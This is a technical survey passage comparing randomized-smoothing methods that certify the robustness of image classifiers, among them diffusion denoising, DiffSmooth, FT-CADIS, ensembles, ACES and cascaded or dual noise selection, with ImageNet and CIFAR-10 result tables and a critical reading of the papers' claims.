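In the dog and cat example, a vote over five runs would return "dog" for 84% of noisy copies instead of 70%, and the certified radius would grow from 0.52σ to 0.98σ. But a vote strengthens whichever class is ahead. If the chain drew a dog in 40% of its runs and a cat in the other 60%, a vote over five would return "dog" for 32% of copies.

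*DensePure* proves that the reverse process recovers the clean image with high probability if the data distribution has a high enough density around that image, so the guarantee is weakest for unusual photographs.

The diffusion model has to run many times per noisy copy, because each copy goes through several runs of several steps, and *DensePure* lists this computation as the method's limitation. In the comparison by Lei and colleagues, five votes took 13.5 times as long as DDS, gained 3.6 points at radius 0.5 and lost accuracy from radius 1.0 on. The losses at larger radii might occur because heavy noise often puts a wrong class ahead. *DiffSmooth*, however, describes DensePure as performing much better than DDS, so DensePure's benefit may depend on the classifier and the settings.

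### Adding a little noise back

DiffSmooth also takes several votes per noisy copy, but it gets them from the classifier, which is usually much cheaper to run than the diffusion model. It uses a classifier that has trained on noisy images:

1. Add noise at level σ to the photograph and denoise it once, as in DDS.
2. Make m copies of the denoised image and add new Gaussian noise to each, at a level σ′ no higher than σ.
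3. Run the noise-trained classifier on all m copies and average its class probabilities.
4. Return the class with the highest average as the vote for this noisy copy.

The method adds local noise just after denoising because the classifier was trained on noisy images, and a denoised image no longer has any noise. The table compares BEiT large with and without this local noise, using the best settings for each radius.

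| How BEiT large handles noise | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 82.0% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Denoiser (DDS) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Noise training and denoiser | 76.2% | 60.2% | 43.8% | 31.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Noise training, denoiser and local noise (DiffSmooth) | 83.8% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |

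Noise training and denoising each certify about 70% of images at radius 0.5, but simply combining them lowers the figure to 60.2%. Adding local noise raises it to 77.2% with the same denoiser and noise-trained models. The full combination beats the better of the two methods alone by 6 points at radius 0.5, 9 at 1.0 and almost 15 at 1.5.

Local noise helps only after the denoiser has removed the smoothing noise. *DiffSmooth* reports a test at σ = 0.5 in which local noise was added on top of the smoothing noise, without denoising, and the images were classified by a noise-trained ResNet-50. Clean accuracy fell from 56.8% to 32.0% with local noise of σ′ = 0.25 and to 2.2% with σ′ = 0.5.

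With BEiT at σ = 1.0, raising σ′ from 0.12 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy from 62.2% to 50.8% but increased certified accuracy at radius 3.0 from 18.6% to 24.8%. In practice, the method adds slightly more local noise than the nominal σ′, by 0.01 or 0.02 on ImageNet, to partly offset the effect of the blur.

*DiffSmooth* also supports the method with a theorem that bounds, with high probability, the distance between the original image and the output of the full reverse process. The bound is too loose to explain the results, because one of its terms is roughly the length of the smoothing noise, about 97 at σ = 0.25. The denoised image could be as far from the original as the noisy copy was and still satisfy the bound. The comparison in the table is much better evidence for the method.

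The main experiments used m = 21, so certifying one image took 10,000 runs of the diffusion model and 210,000 runs of the classifier. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, this took 776 seconds per image, 38% longer than the 564 seconds at m = 1. Denoising alone took 553 seconds. The published timings cover only the ResNet-50, but BEiT large has about twelve times as many parameters, so the extra classifier runs must take considerably longer with it.

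The extra classifier runs don't fully explain the advantage over DDS. A further test used only 2,000 noisy copies with m = 5, which gives 10,000 classifier runs, as in DDS, with only a fifth of the denoising. BEiT still reached a certified accuracy of 75.6% at radius 0.5, 60.0% at radius 1.0 and 34.9% at radius 2.0, ahead of DDS at all three. At radius 1.5 it dropped from 53.0% to 40.1%, mostly because using fewer copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even a unanimous vote of 2,000 copies at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of only 1.35, so certifying 1.5 requires the noisier setting of σ = 1.0.

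Results with smaller classifiers are weaker. A ResNet-50 with SmoothAdv training reached 59.2% at radius 0.5 with DiffSmooth, about two points more than MACER achieved without a denoiser. In the comparison by Lei and colleagues, which didn't use BEiT large, DiffSmooth was about one point ahead of DDS at radius 0.5 and five points behind it at radius 1.0.

### Fine-tuning on the images that keep their class

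The methods so far use a classifier that has had only ordinary or noise-augmented training. Another option is to train it on denoised images. Carlini and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that even plain fine-tuning on these images helps. Jang and colleagues object that this also trains the classifier on hallucinated images. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, the classifier is still trained to answer "dog" and learns to associate cat features with dogs.

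Their method is FT-CADIS, short for fine-tuning with confidence-aware denoised image selection. For each training photograph with label y, it creates M denoised copies from independent noise and asks the current classifier to label them. It keeps the copies for which y is the top class and treats the others as hallucinated. The selection loss is

L_select = (1/M) × sum over the kept copies of −log C(copy)_y.

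At the start of training, the classifier sometimes gets all M copies wrong, which would leave nothing to train on. FT-CADIS then keeps the copy that the classifier scores highest for the correct label y.

Selection alone gives the classifier no reason to be stable, so the method adds an adversarial loss. It applies only to photographs whose M copies all keep their class:

L_adv = the largest value, over all copies and all changes of length up to ε, of KL(C(copy + change), average prediction).

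Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average is over the classifier's predictions for the M copies. An attack with a few gradient steps searches for the worst change. The total loss is L_select + λL_adv, where λ sets how much clean accuracy to trade for larger radii. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used M = 2, ε = 0.25, a single attack step and a λ of 1 or 2.

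The parts of the loss were tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0. The average certified radius in the table includes misclassified images, which are given a radius of zero.

| Fine-tuning loss | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 0.633 | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| The same, plus L_adv | 0.726 | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
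| L_select plus L_adv (FT-CADIS) | 0.784 | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| L_select plus L_adv on every photograph | 0.374 | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The adversarial loss accounts for more of the improvement than the selection does. It has to exclude photographs with hallucinated copies, because without that restriction the classifier performed little better than guessing.

Jang and colleagues expected selecting copies to protect accuracy, as the argument about false labels predicts, but in this test it lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised certified accuracy by one or two points at radii 1.0 and 1.5. A likely reason is that "hallucinated" here means "misclassified", so the discarded copies include hard but legible ones. Dropping them concentrates training on photographs that the classifier already gets right. This helps with certificates, since a large radius needs nearly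 unanimous votes, but it makes the classifier get some borderline images wrong.

The set of kept copies also has to be updated as the classifier trains. When Jang and colleagues fixed the set at the start, the average certified radius at σ = 1.0 fell from 0.783 to 0.626. After some training, the classifier could evidently correctly classify many copies that it had originally got wrong.

#### Updating one per cent of the weights

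On ImageNet, FT-CADIS freezes most of the classifier's weights and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from language models. LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix W instead of changing W directly, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. In a ViT-B/16, W has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, while B and A with an inner dimension of 4 have only 6,144 together.

Jang and colleagues adapted two matrices in each attention layer this way and retrained the output layer, for a total of 0.9 million trained weights out of 87 million. About 770,000 of these are in the output layer and only about 150,000 are in the LoRA matrices. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 1.001, compared with 1.013 when they fine-tuned all the weights. Training time fell only from 11.2 to 8.4 GPU-days, because they still had to denoise the training images.

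The ImageNet results come from 1,000 test images with 10,000 noisy copies each:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.1% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 66.2% | 60.7% | 54.0% | 46.4% | 39.4% | 30.7% |

FT-CADIS matches the certified accuracy of DDS at radius 0.5 and exceeds it by 6 points at radius 1.0 and 10 points at radius 2.0. Fine-tuning helps most at σ = 1.0, where denoising does the most damage. At that noise level, clean accuracy is 6 points higher than with DDS, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is almost 11 points higher.

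The two classifiers differ in architecture, size and pre-training, so the ImageNet comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 comparison does, because Jang and colleagues used the same transformer and denoiser as Carlini and colleagues and also certified the full test set. Compared with plain fine-tuning, FT-CADIS raised certified accuracy from 79.3% to 80.3% at radius 0.25, from 65.5% to 68.4% at radius 0.5 and from 35.5% to 39.9% at radius 1.0.

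### Training against the worst noise

Hedayatnia and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion about which denoised images to train on. Where FT-CADIS discards the copies that the classifier gets wrong, they go looking for them. They describe the mismatch between denoised images and ordinary photographs as a covariate shift, the statistical term for a change in a model's inputs between training and use. Because the shift comes from wrong estimates of the noise, they want the classifier to withstand the noise that causes the worst errors. Their objective is to choose the classifier's weights to minimise the average, over training images, of

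max over noise of −log C(estimate of x from that noise)_y.

Plain fine-tuning has the same loss but averages over random noise instead of taking the maximum.

Taken literally, the maximum is useless as a training target. Gaussian noise can in principle take any value, including one that turns a dog photograph into a cat photograph. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search only near a random starting point:

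1. Draw a noise vector, add it to the image and denoise once.
2. Compute how the classification loss changes with each number in the noise vector.
3. Move every number by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Add the changed noise to the original image, denoise again and train the classifier on the result with the correct label.

The ImageNet experiments used one step of 0.05, which changed each number in the noise by a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. Adding something to the noise is the same as adding it to the image, so the search amounts to an adversarial attack on a noisy image. The procedure is very close to SmoothAdv with a single noise vector, except that the attack has to pass through a denoiser. At σ = 0.5, one step changes each number in the image by about six brightness levels, giving a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of roughly 10, which is large by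 the standards of this field.

The classifier for ImageNet was the base version of BEiT-v2, with 87 million parameters. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran DDS with this classifier, with and without plain fine-tuning, so their comparison holds the classifier fixed:

| Method | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
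| DDS with plain fine-tuning | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| DDS with worst-case training | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

Plain fine-tuning adds 5 to 9 points at every radius, and worst-case training adds another 1 to 7. Clean accuracy also rises, from 73% to 79% at σ = 0.5. The pattern is plausible and matches the effect of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. However, the test used only 100 images, so each point is a single image. For a result of 74 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 82%. The differences between rows may be more reliable than that if all three methods were tested on the same images, but a one-point lead at radius 2.0 is too small to be meaningful.

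The reported average certified radii also need correcting. Hedayatnia and colleagues define the average over all test images, counting misclassified ones as zero, and report 1.367 for their method at σ = 0.5. But the average can't exceed 1.26, because the largest certifiable radius with 10,000 copies at this noise level is 1.6 and only 79% of images were classified correctly. A value of 1.367 would be possible as an average over the correctly classified images alone. Multiplying it by 0.79 would then give an average over all images of 1.08, close to the 1.06 of DiffSmooth with BEiT large and the 1.00 of FT-CADIS.

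### Which method certifies the most images

The papers behind these methods all claim the best results so far, but they rarely compare their methods with one another. Comparing the ImageNet figures at each noise level makes the claims easier to judge. Every row uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and the same 552-million-parameter diffusion model or its published equivalent.

| Method | Classifier | Test images | Radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 | Radius 0.5, σ = 0.5 | Radius 1.0, σ = 0.5 | Radius 1.5, σ = 0.5 | Radius 2.0, σ = 1.0 |
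|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | BEiT large | 1,000 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT large, noise-trained | 500 | 77.2% | 72.6% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% |
| FT-CADIS | ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 71.9% | 69.3% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Worst-case training | BEiT-v2 base, fine-tuned | 100 | – | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

DiffSmooth has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5, at 77.2%. It leads FT-CADIS by 5 percentage points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Worst-case training has no result at σ = 0.25, the noise level at which the other methods do best at this radius. At σ = 0.5, worst-case training has the highest accuracy for this radius, but it leads DiffSmooth by less than 2 percentage points.

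The methods in the last three rows are too close to rank at radius 1.0 (60% to 64%) and at radius 2.0 (37% to 40%). All three are clearly ahead of DDS at radius 1.0 and above, except that worst-case training's lead at radius 1.0 is less certain because the sample is small.

The papers make stronger claims than this. Jang and colleagues report that FT-CADIS beats all existing methods at every radius on ImageNet, but their table leaves out DiffSmooth, which had already reported higher figures at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results at all radii but compare their method only with versions of DDS. The abstract of *DiffSmooth* reports an improvement from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5, but its own results table lists 38.4% for BEiT with noise training, which reduces the gain to a still large 14.6 points. *DensePure* also claims the best certified robustness of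 its time. None of the three later papers includes it in its ImageNet results table, so DiffSmooth's first place at radius 0.5 is provisional.

Some of DiffSmooth's best results may be too high because they were selected from nine combinations of σ and σ′, all certified on the same 500 images. The effect is probably small at σ = 0.5, where σ′ = 0.25 alone gives certified accuracy of 71.8% at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0 and 52.8% at 1.5, with 79.2% clean accuracy.

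The classifiers also differ. FT-CADIS and worst-case training get similar results at radii 1.0 and 2.0 with networks less than a third the size of DiffSmooth's BEiT large. DiffSmooth's classifier was never trained on denoised images. *DiffSmooth* gives the computation required as the reason for skipping that step on ImageNet, but Jang and colleagues later did it in about 51 hours on four GPUs for each noise level. None of these papers tests local noise and fine-tuning on denoised images together. Noise training and denoising worked worse together than separately until DiffSmooth added a third component, so the gains from local noise and fine-tuning may not add up.

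## Combining several models and noise levels

The methods in the previous section each improve one base classifier at one noise level. Researchers have also tried to certify more images by combining several classifiers. Some average the outputs of networks trained for the same noise level, so that the networks' errors partly cancel. Others choose among several noise levels for each image, since some photographs stay recognisable under far more noise than others.

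### Averaging networks at one noise level

An image's certified radius depends on how consistently the base classifier labels noisy copies of it. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, improved this consistency by averaging the raw class scores of several networks on each noisy copy. The networks had the same architecture and training method but different random seeds. The class with the highest average score gets that copy's vote. The smoothing theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including an ensemble.

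The reason this helps lies in the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. The margin varies from one noisy copy to the next, and the vote goes wrong whenever it falls below zero. Averaging leaves the mean margin where it was but reduces the variation around it. If the margins of any two networks have a correlation of ζ, averaging k networks multiplies the variance by

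(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

The factor is 1/k for independent networks (ζ = 0) and 1 for identical ones (ζ = 1), so averaging identical networks does nothing. In between, the factor approaches ζ as k grows, so adding more networks eventually stops helping.

As a simplified case, suppose there are only two classes and the margin follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of correct votes is then Φ(m/s), and the smoothing formula gives a radius of σ × m/s. If m = s, a single network labels 84% of the copies correctly and the radius is σ. Averaging three networks with ζ = 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, which raises the share of correct votes to 89% and the radius to 1.22σ. Averaging more such networks can raise the radius to at most 1.41σ.

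If the mean margin is negative, the same reduction in variance makes the wrong answer more consistent. We should therefore expect an ensemble to enlarge the certified radii of images the networks already classify correctly, but to do little for clean accuracy.

Taking more noisy copies can't replace averaging several networks, because averaging raises the share of correct votes, while extra copies only make the estimate of that share more precise. Horváth and colleagues modelled both options for one CIFAR-10 image near a decision boundary. Going from one network to 50 increased the expected certified radius by 191%. Using the same computation to run one network on 50 times as many copies increased it by 28%.

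On ImageNet, they compared single ResNet-50 networks with ensembles of three, using 500 test images and 100,000 noisy copies each. These are the results at σ = 1.0:

| Training method | Networks | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 1 | 0.875 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 12.2% |
| Noise augmentation | 3 | 0.968 | 43.8% | 34.4% | 23.2% | 15.4% |
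| Consistency regularization | 1 | 1.022 | 43.2% | 35.0% | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Consistency regularization | 3 | 1.108 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 20.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 1.011 | 40.6% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 18.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 3 | 1.065 | 38.6% | 34.0% | 27.6% | 21.2% |

Ensembles add 2 to 4 points of certified accuracy at radii 2.0 and 3.0, but clean accuracy barely changes, except with SmoothAdv, where it falls by two points. This pattern fits the argument about margins. In the CIFAR-10 tests, three to five networks gave most of the improvement.

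Yang and colleagues' DRT, the other ensemble method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison, also trains the networks to differ from one another. According to the formula, this should lower ζ and so raise the limit on what averaging can achieve. In the comparison, DRT led the ensembles of Horváth and colleagues by about two points at radii 2.0 and 3.0, roughly the sampling error, and trailed them by ten at radius 0.5. The two groups trained their networks separately, so these figures don't isolate the effect of making the networks differ. Neither method's ImageNet results use a large pre-trained classifier, so they don't show how much averaging would improve a model like BEiT large.

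Running three networks also takes three times as much computation. Horváth and colleagues avoided much of this with two shortcuts. The first applies when the user only wants to know whether an image reaches a particular radius. The procedure starts with 100 noisy copies and moves on to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only while the answer remains unclear. Each of the four stages gets a quarter of the permitted failure probability. The second shortcut stops evaluating the ensemble on a noisy copy once the first few networks agree. For ten networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the staged procedure needed 55 times fewer copies than the standard one, and the two shortcuts together made certification 67 times faster. The speedup shrinks at larger radii. The staged procedure also shows only that an image passed, not how large its radius could have been.

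### Sending some images to an unprotected network

At σ = 1.0, even the best of these ensembles misclassifies more than half of unaltered photographs. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Robust and Accurate* with ACES, which combines a smoothed network, whose predictions can be certified, with an ordinary network that is more accurate but has no certificates. A selector routes each image to one of the two.

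The selector's decision also needs a certificate, because an attacker could otherwise perturb the image just enough to make the selector send it to the unprotected network. ACES therefore smooths the selector too. For each noisy copy of the image, the selector computes the entropy of the certifying network's class probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. If the entropy is at most a threshold θ, the copy counts as a vote for the certifying network. The majority vote decides which network is used, and the smoothing theorem gives a radius within which that decision cannot change.

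If the selector chooses the certifying network, the certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the selection and the classification. If it chooses the ordinary network, the image gets a label but no certificate. If the selector's vote is too close to decide between the networks, ACES returns a class only when both networks agree on it. Each of the two statistical tests gets half of the failure probability.

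The threshold can be changed without retraining anything. For their ImageNet experiment at σ = 0.5, Horváth and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with consistency regularization to issue certificates and an EfficientNet-B7 as the ordinary network:

| Threshold θ | Images sent to the certifying network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
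| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% |

Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by almost 12 points and reduces certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by only 3 points. The first images to move to the ordinary network are mostly ones the smoothed network could not have certified anyway.

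The added accuracy comes without certified robustness, however. At θ = 0.1, ACES classifies 80% of images correctly but certifies only 33.6% even at radius 0.25, so an attacker may be able to change the correct answer on nearly half of all images with a tiny perturbation. ACES also can't certify more images than its certifying network does alone. A stronger base classifier has since improved both clean and certified accuracy more than the selector did. At σ = 0.5, DDS with BEiT large has slightly higher clean accuracy than ACES at θ = 0.2, and its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 18 points higher.

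### Starting with heavy noise and working down

ACES uses the same noise level for every network that produces certificates. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin instead select from several noise levels for each image. Diffusion models suit this well because the same denoiser and classifier can be used at every level.

Their procedure, cascaded smoothing, starts at the highest σ. If the leading class clearly has more than half of the votes, the procedure returns that class. If the leading class clearly has less than half, the procedure repeats the vote at the next lower σ. It abstains if the sample is too small to tell which is true, or if no lower level remains. An image that tolerates heavy noise can therefore get a large certified radius, and one that doesn't can still get a correct label at a lower σ.

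An attacker has two ways to change the result. One is to overturn the vote at the level where the procedure stopped. The other is to give a wrong class a majority at one of the higher levels, where the procedure had found no majority and moved on. The certified radius therefore has to cover both. Suppose the procedure stopped at level σₖ, where the winning class has a share of at least p. For each higher level σⱼ, let q be an upper bound on the share of the strongest wrong class there. The radius is the smallest of

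σₖΦ⁻¹(p) and σⱼΦ⁻¹(1 − q) for every higher level j.

Suppose that at σ = 1.0 a photograph of a husky gets 45% of its votes for "husky" and 30% for "malamute". Neither has a majority, so the procedure drops to σ = 0.5, where "husky" gets 90%. That vote alone would certify a radius of 0.64. But a perturbation of length 0.52 might give "malamute" a majority at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.52.

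#### Why the cascade uses too much noise

The cascade stops at the first level with a majority, however small. If the correct class has 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the procedure returns it with a radius of 0.13. The same image might get 98% of the votes at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.51, but the procedure doesn't test that level because it has already stopped. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* identifies this as the main weakness of the method.

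A wrong majority under heavy noise does more damage than no majority, because the cascade stops before reaching the lower noise level at which the classifier would have been right. In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 experiments with DDS at σ = 1.0, 43.8% of images were errors without a majority and 7.6% were errors with one. Cascading over three noise levels reduced errors without a majority to 5.0% but increased errors with one to 14.5%. Raising the majority required to stop from 50% to 60% increased clean accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

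They tried to correct the wrong majorities by fine-tuning the diffusion model on two noisy copies of each image. If the classifier gave both denoised copies the same wrong label, the loss pushed the second prediction away from that label without changing the first, so that the votes would split and the cascade would move on. Copies with a correct or unconfident prediction got an ordinary loss that favoured the right class. Fine-tuning on ImageNet took about four days on eight GPUs.

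The results below use the CLIP-trained ViT-B/16 whose DDS figures appeared earlier:

| Method | Noise levels | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.25, 0.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 0.25, 0.5 | 76.6% | 54.6% | 39.8% | 23.0% | 0% |
| DDS | 1.0 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
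| Cascade | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

Adding σ = 0.25 below σ = 0.5 raises clean accuracy by nine points without fine-tuning and leaves certified accuracy about the same. Jeong and Shin emphasise the larger gains of the three-level cascade over DDS at σ = 1.0, which was a very weak classifier in this experiment. Compared with DDS at σ = 0.5, the three-level cascade with the fine-tuned denoiser loses 8 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 11 at radius 1.0, but has better clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 14.1% at radius 2.0.

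### Letting a smoothed estimator choose the noise

Choosing σ separately for each image could give each one its largest radius, but it breaks the original proof, which compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If the attacker's change also alters the choice of σ, the two votes are no longer comparable. Some earlier methods avoided this by storing a region around each test image and fixing σ inside it, but their results then depended on which images the system had already processed.

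Sun, Mao and Vechev solved the problem in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) by certifying the choice of σ. Their theorem rests on the observation that σ doesn't have to be the same everywhere. It only has to stay constant in the neighbourhood that the certificate covers. Let σ(x) be the noise level chosen for image x, and let g(x, σ) be the smoothed classifier's answer for x at level σ. Suppose that:

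- σ(x) has the same value for every image within distance R_σ of x₀;
- with the noise fixed at σ(x₀), the answer of g stays the same within distance R_c of x₀.

Then for every x closer to x₀ than the smaller of R_σ and R_c,

g(x, σ(x)) = g(x, σ(x₀)) = g(x₀, σ(x₀)).

The first equality holds because the choice of σ hasn't changed, and the second is the ordinary smoothing certificate. Outside that neighbourhood, σ(x) can vary in any way.

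Both radii come from sampling, so each may fail. If the first fails with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, the probability that at least one fails is at most α + β, even if the failures are correlated. Sun and colleagues keep the total at the usual 0.001 by allowing 0.0005 for each. With 10,000 copies, this shrinks the radius for a unanimous vote only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

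To classify and certify an image, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Add noise at a fixed level σ_e to many copies of the image and denoise each copy once.
2. Run a small network, the estimator, on every denoised copy. It votes for one of the candidate noise levels.
3. Take the winning level as σ and compute R_σ from the estimator's votes.
4. Run ordinary DDS at that σ to get the class and R_c.
5. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

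The estimator is a classifier whose classes are noise levels, so the smoothing theorem applies to it directly. Sun and colleagues set σ_e at least as high as the largest candidate noise level, since a lower value would cap the final radius.

#### One image worked through

In a hypothetical example, the input is a photograph of a lighthouse, the candidate noise levels are 0.5 and 1.0, and σ_e = 1.0. The estimator assigns 7,000 of 10,000 noisy copies to σ = 0.5 and the other 3,000 to σ = 1.0. The lower confidence bound on the share assigned to σ = 0.5 is about 0.685, so R_σ = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.685) ≈ 0.48.

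The classifier then runs at σ = 0.5 and labels 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies "lighthouse". The lower bound on the probability of that label is about 0.942, so R_c = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.942) ≈ 0.79. The certified radius is 0.48, the smaller of the two radii.

The estimator chose a good noise level here. If the classifier had labelled only 6,000 copies correctly at σ = 1.0, the radius at that level would have been 0.21. Yet the lighthouse doesn't count towards certified accuracy at radius 0.5, although plain DDS with σ fixed at 0.5 would have certified it well beyond that radius. A perturbation of length 0.6 might switch the estimator to σ = 1.0, where nothing is known about the classifier's answer. To keep the full 0.79, the estimator would need a share of about 79%. It has to choose the right noise level and keep choosing it when the image is perturbed.

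#### Training the estimator

To obtain training labels, Sun and colleagues certified every training image at each candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. They discarded images with no certificate at any level. Some wrong choices matter more than others, so the estimator's target is a probability for each level instead of a single best level:

target for σᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ),

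where Rᵢ is the image's radius at level i. For an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at three levels, the targets are 14%, 71% and 14%. For an image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, they are 32%, 36% and 32%, and a mistake costs little. The loss also includes consistency regularization, which makes the estimator's votes agree across noisy copies and so enlarges R_σ. Finally, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, with the noise for each image set by the trained estimator.

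On ImageNet, the estimator is a ResNet-50. The denoiser is the same diffusion model as in the original DDS, and the classifier is the same BEiT large model. Computing the labels alone took 42 hours on 128 GPUs. The overhead at test time is moderate. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for DDS and an average of 20.2 for multi-scale smoothing.

### What choosing the noise level gains on ImageNet

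Sun and colleagues report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over multi-scale smoothing at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains. In percentage points they are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8, as the full results show:

| Method | Noise levels | Fine-tuned part | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.5 | none | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
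| DDS | 1.0 | none | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual | 0.5, 1.0 | none | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multi-scale | 0.5, 1.0 | denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 0.5, 1.0 | classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

All the figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test on 500 images and a standard error of about two points. The gain at radius 1.5 could therefore be partly due to chance. At radius 2.0, multi-scale smoothing is ahead by 8 points. The two methods also differ in which part was fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they choose σ.

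DDS at σ = 0.5 (first row), with no estimator and no fine-tuning, certifies more images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 than Dual with a fine-tuned classifier, and has about the same clean accuracy. With the unmodified classifier, Dual trails DDS at σ = 0.5 by 10 points at radius 0.5 and 12 at radius 1.0, and it trails DDS at σ = 1.0 by 8 points at radius 2.0. Plain fine-tuning added 5 to 9 points to DDS in Hedayatnia and colleagues' small test, so DDS with a fixed σ of 0.5 would probably have led by more if its classifier had also been fine-tuned.

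Dual's gain over that row is the 17% at radius 2.0, where a classifier with σ = 0.5 can certify nothing. Choosing σ for each image therefore lets a single deployed system cover a wider range of radii. Compared with the best fixed level, certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0 is about 4 points lower for Dual, and 9 and 11 points lower for multi-scale smoothing. On this evidence, a fixed σ is the better choice for someone who cares about one particular radius.

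Even the wider range may not require choosing among noise levels, although *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes strong performance at both small and large radii as unattainable with one global σ. With σ fixed at 1.0, Jang and colleagues' FT-CADIS matches Dual's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and beats it by 22 points at radius 2.0, though its clean accuracy is 8 points lower. The classifiers and test images differ, and Sun and colleagues' own runs of DDS scored 2 to 6 points below the original figures, but such differences in testing are too small to explain a 22-point gap. Training the classifier to handle heavy noise seems to have helped more than assigning images lower noise levels.

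The two approaches are compatible in principle. The theorem allows a different classifier at each noise level, so the estimator could send each image to the specialist that suits it. Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with one specialist for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, and the combined system improved when the specialists were stronger. They didn't try it on ImageNet, where a natural test would pair an accurate low-noise classifier with FT-CADIS at σ = 1.0.

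Offering more noise levels is less promising. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, adding 0.75 to the candidates 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%. With more options, the estimator probably chooses less accurately and its votes split more often, and a split vote makes R_σ small. Restricting the candidates to 0.25 and 0.5 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 48.4%, but left no inputs certified at radius 2.0.

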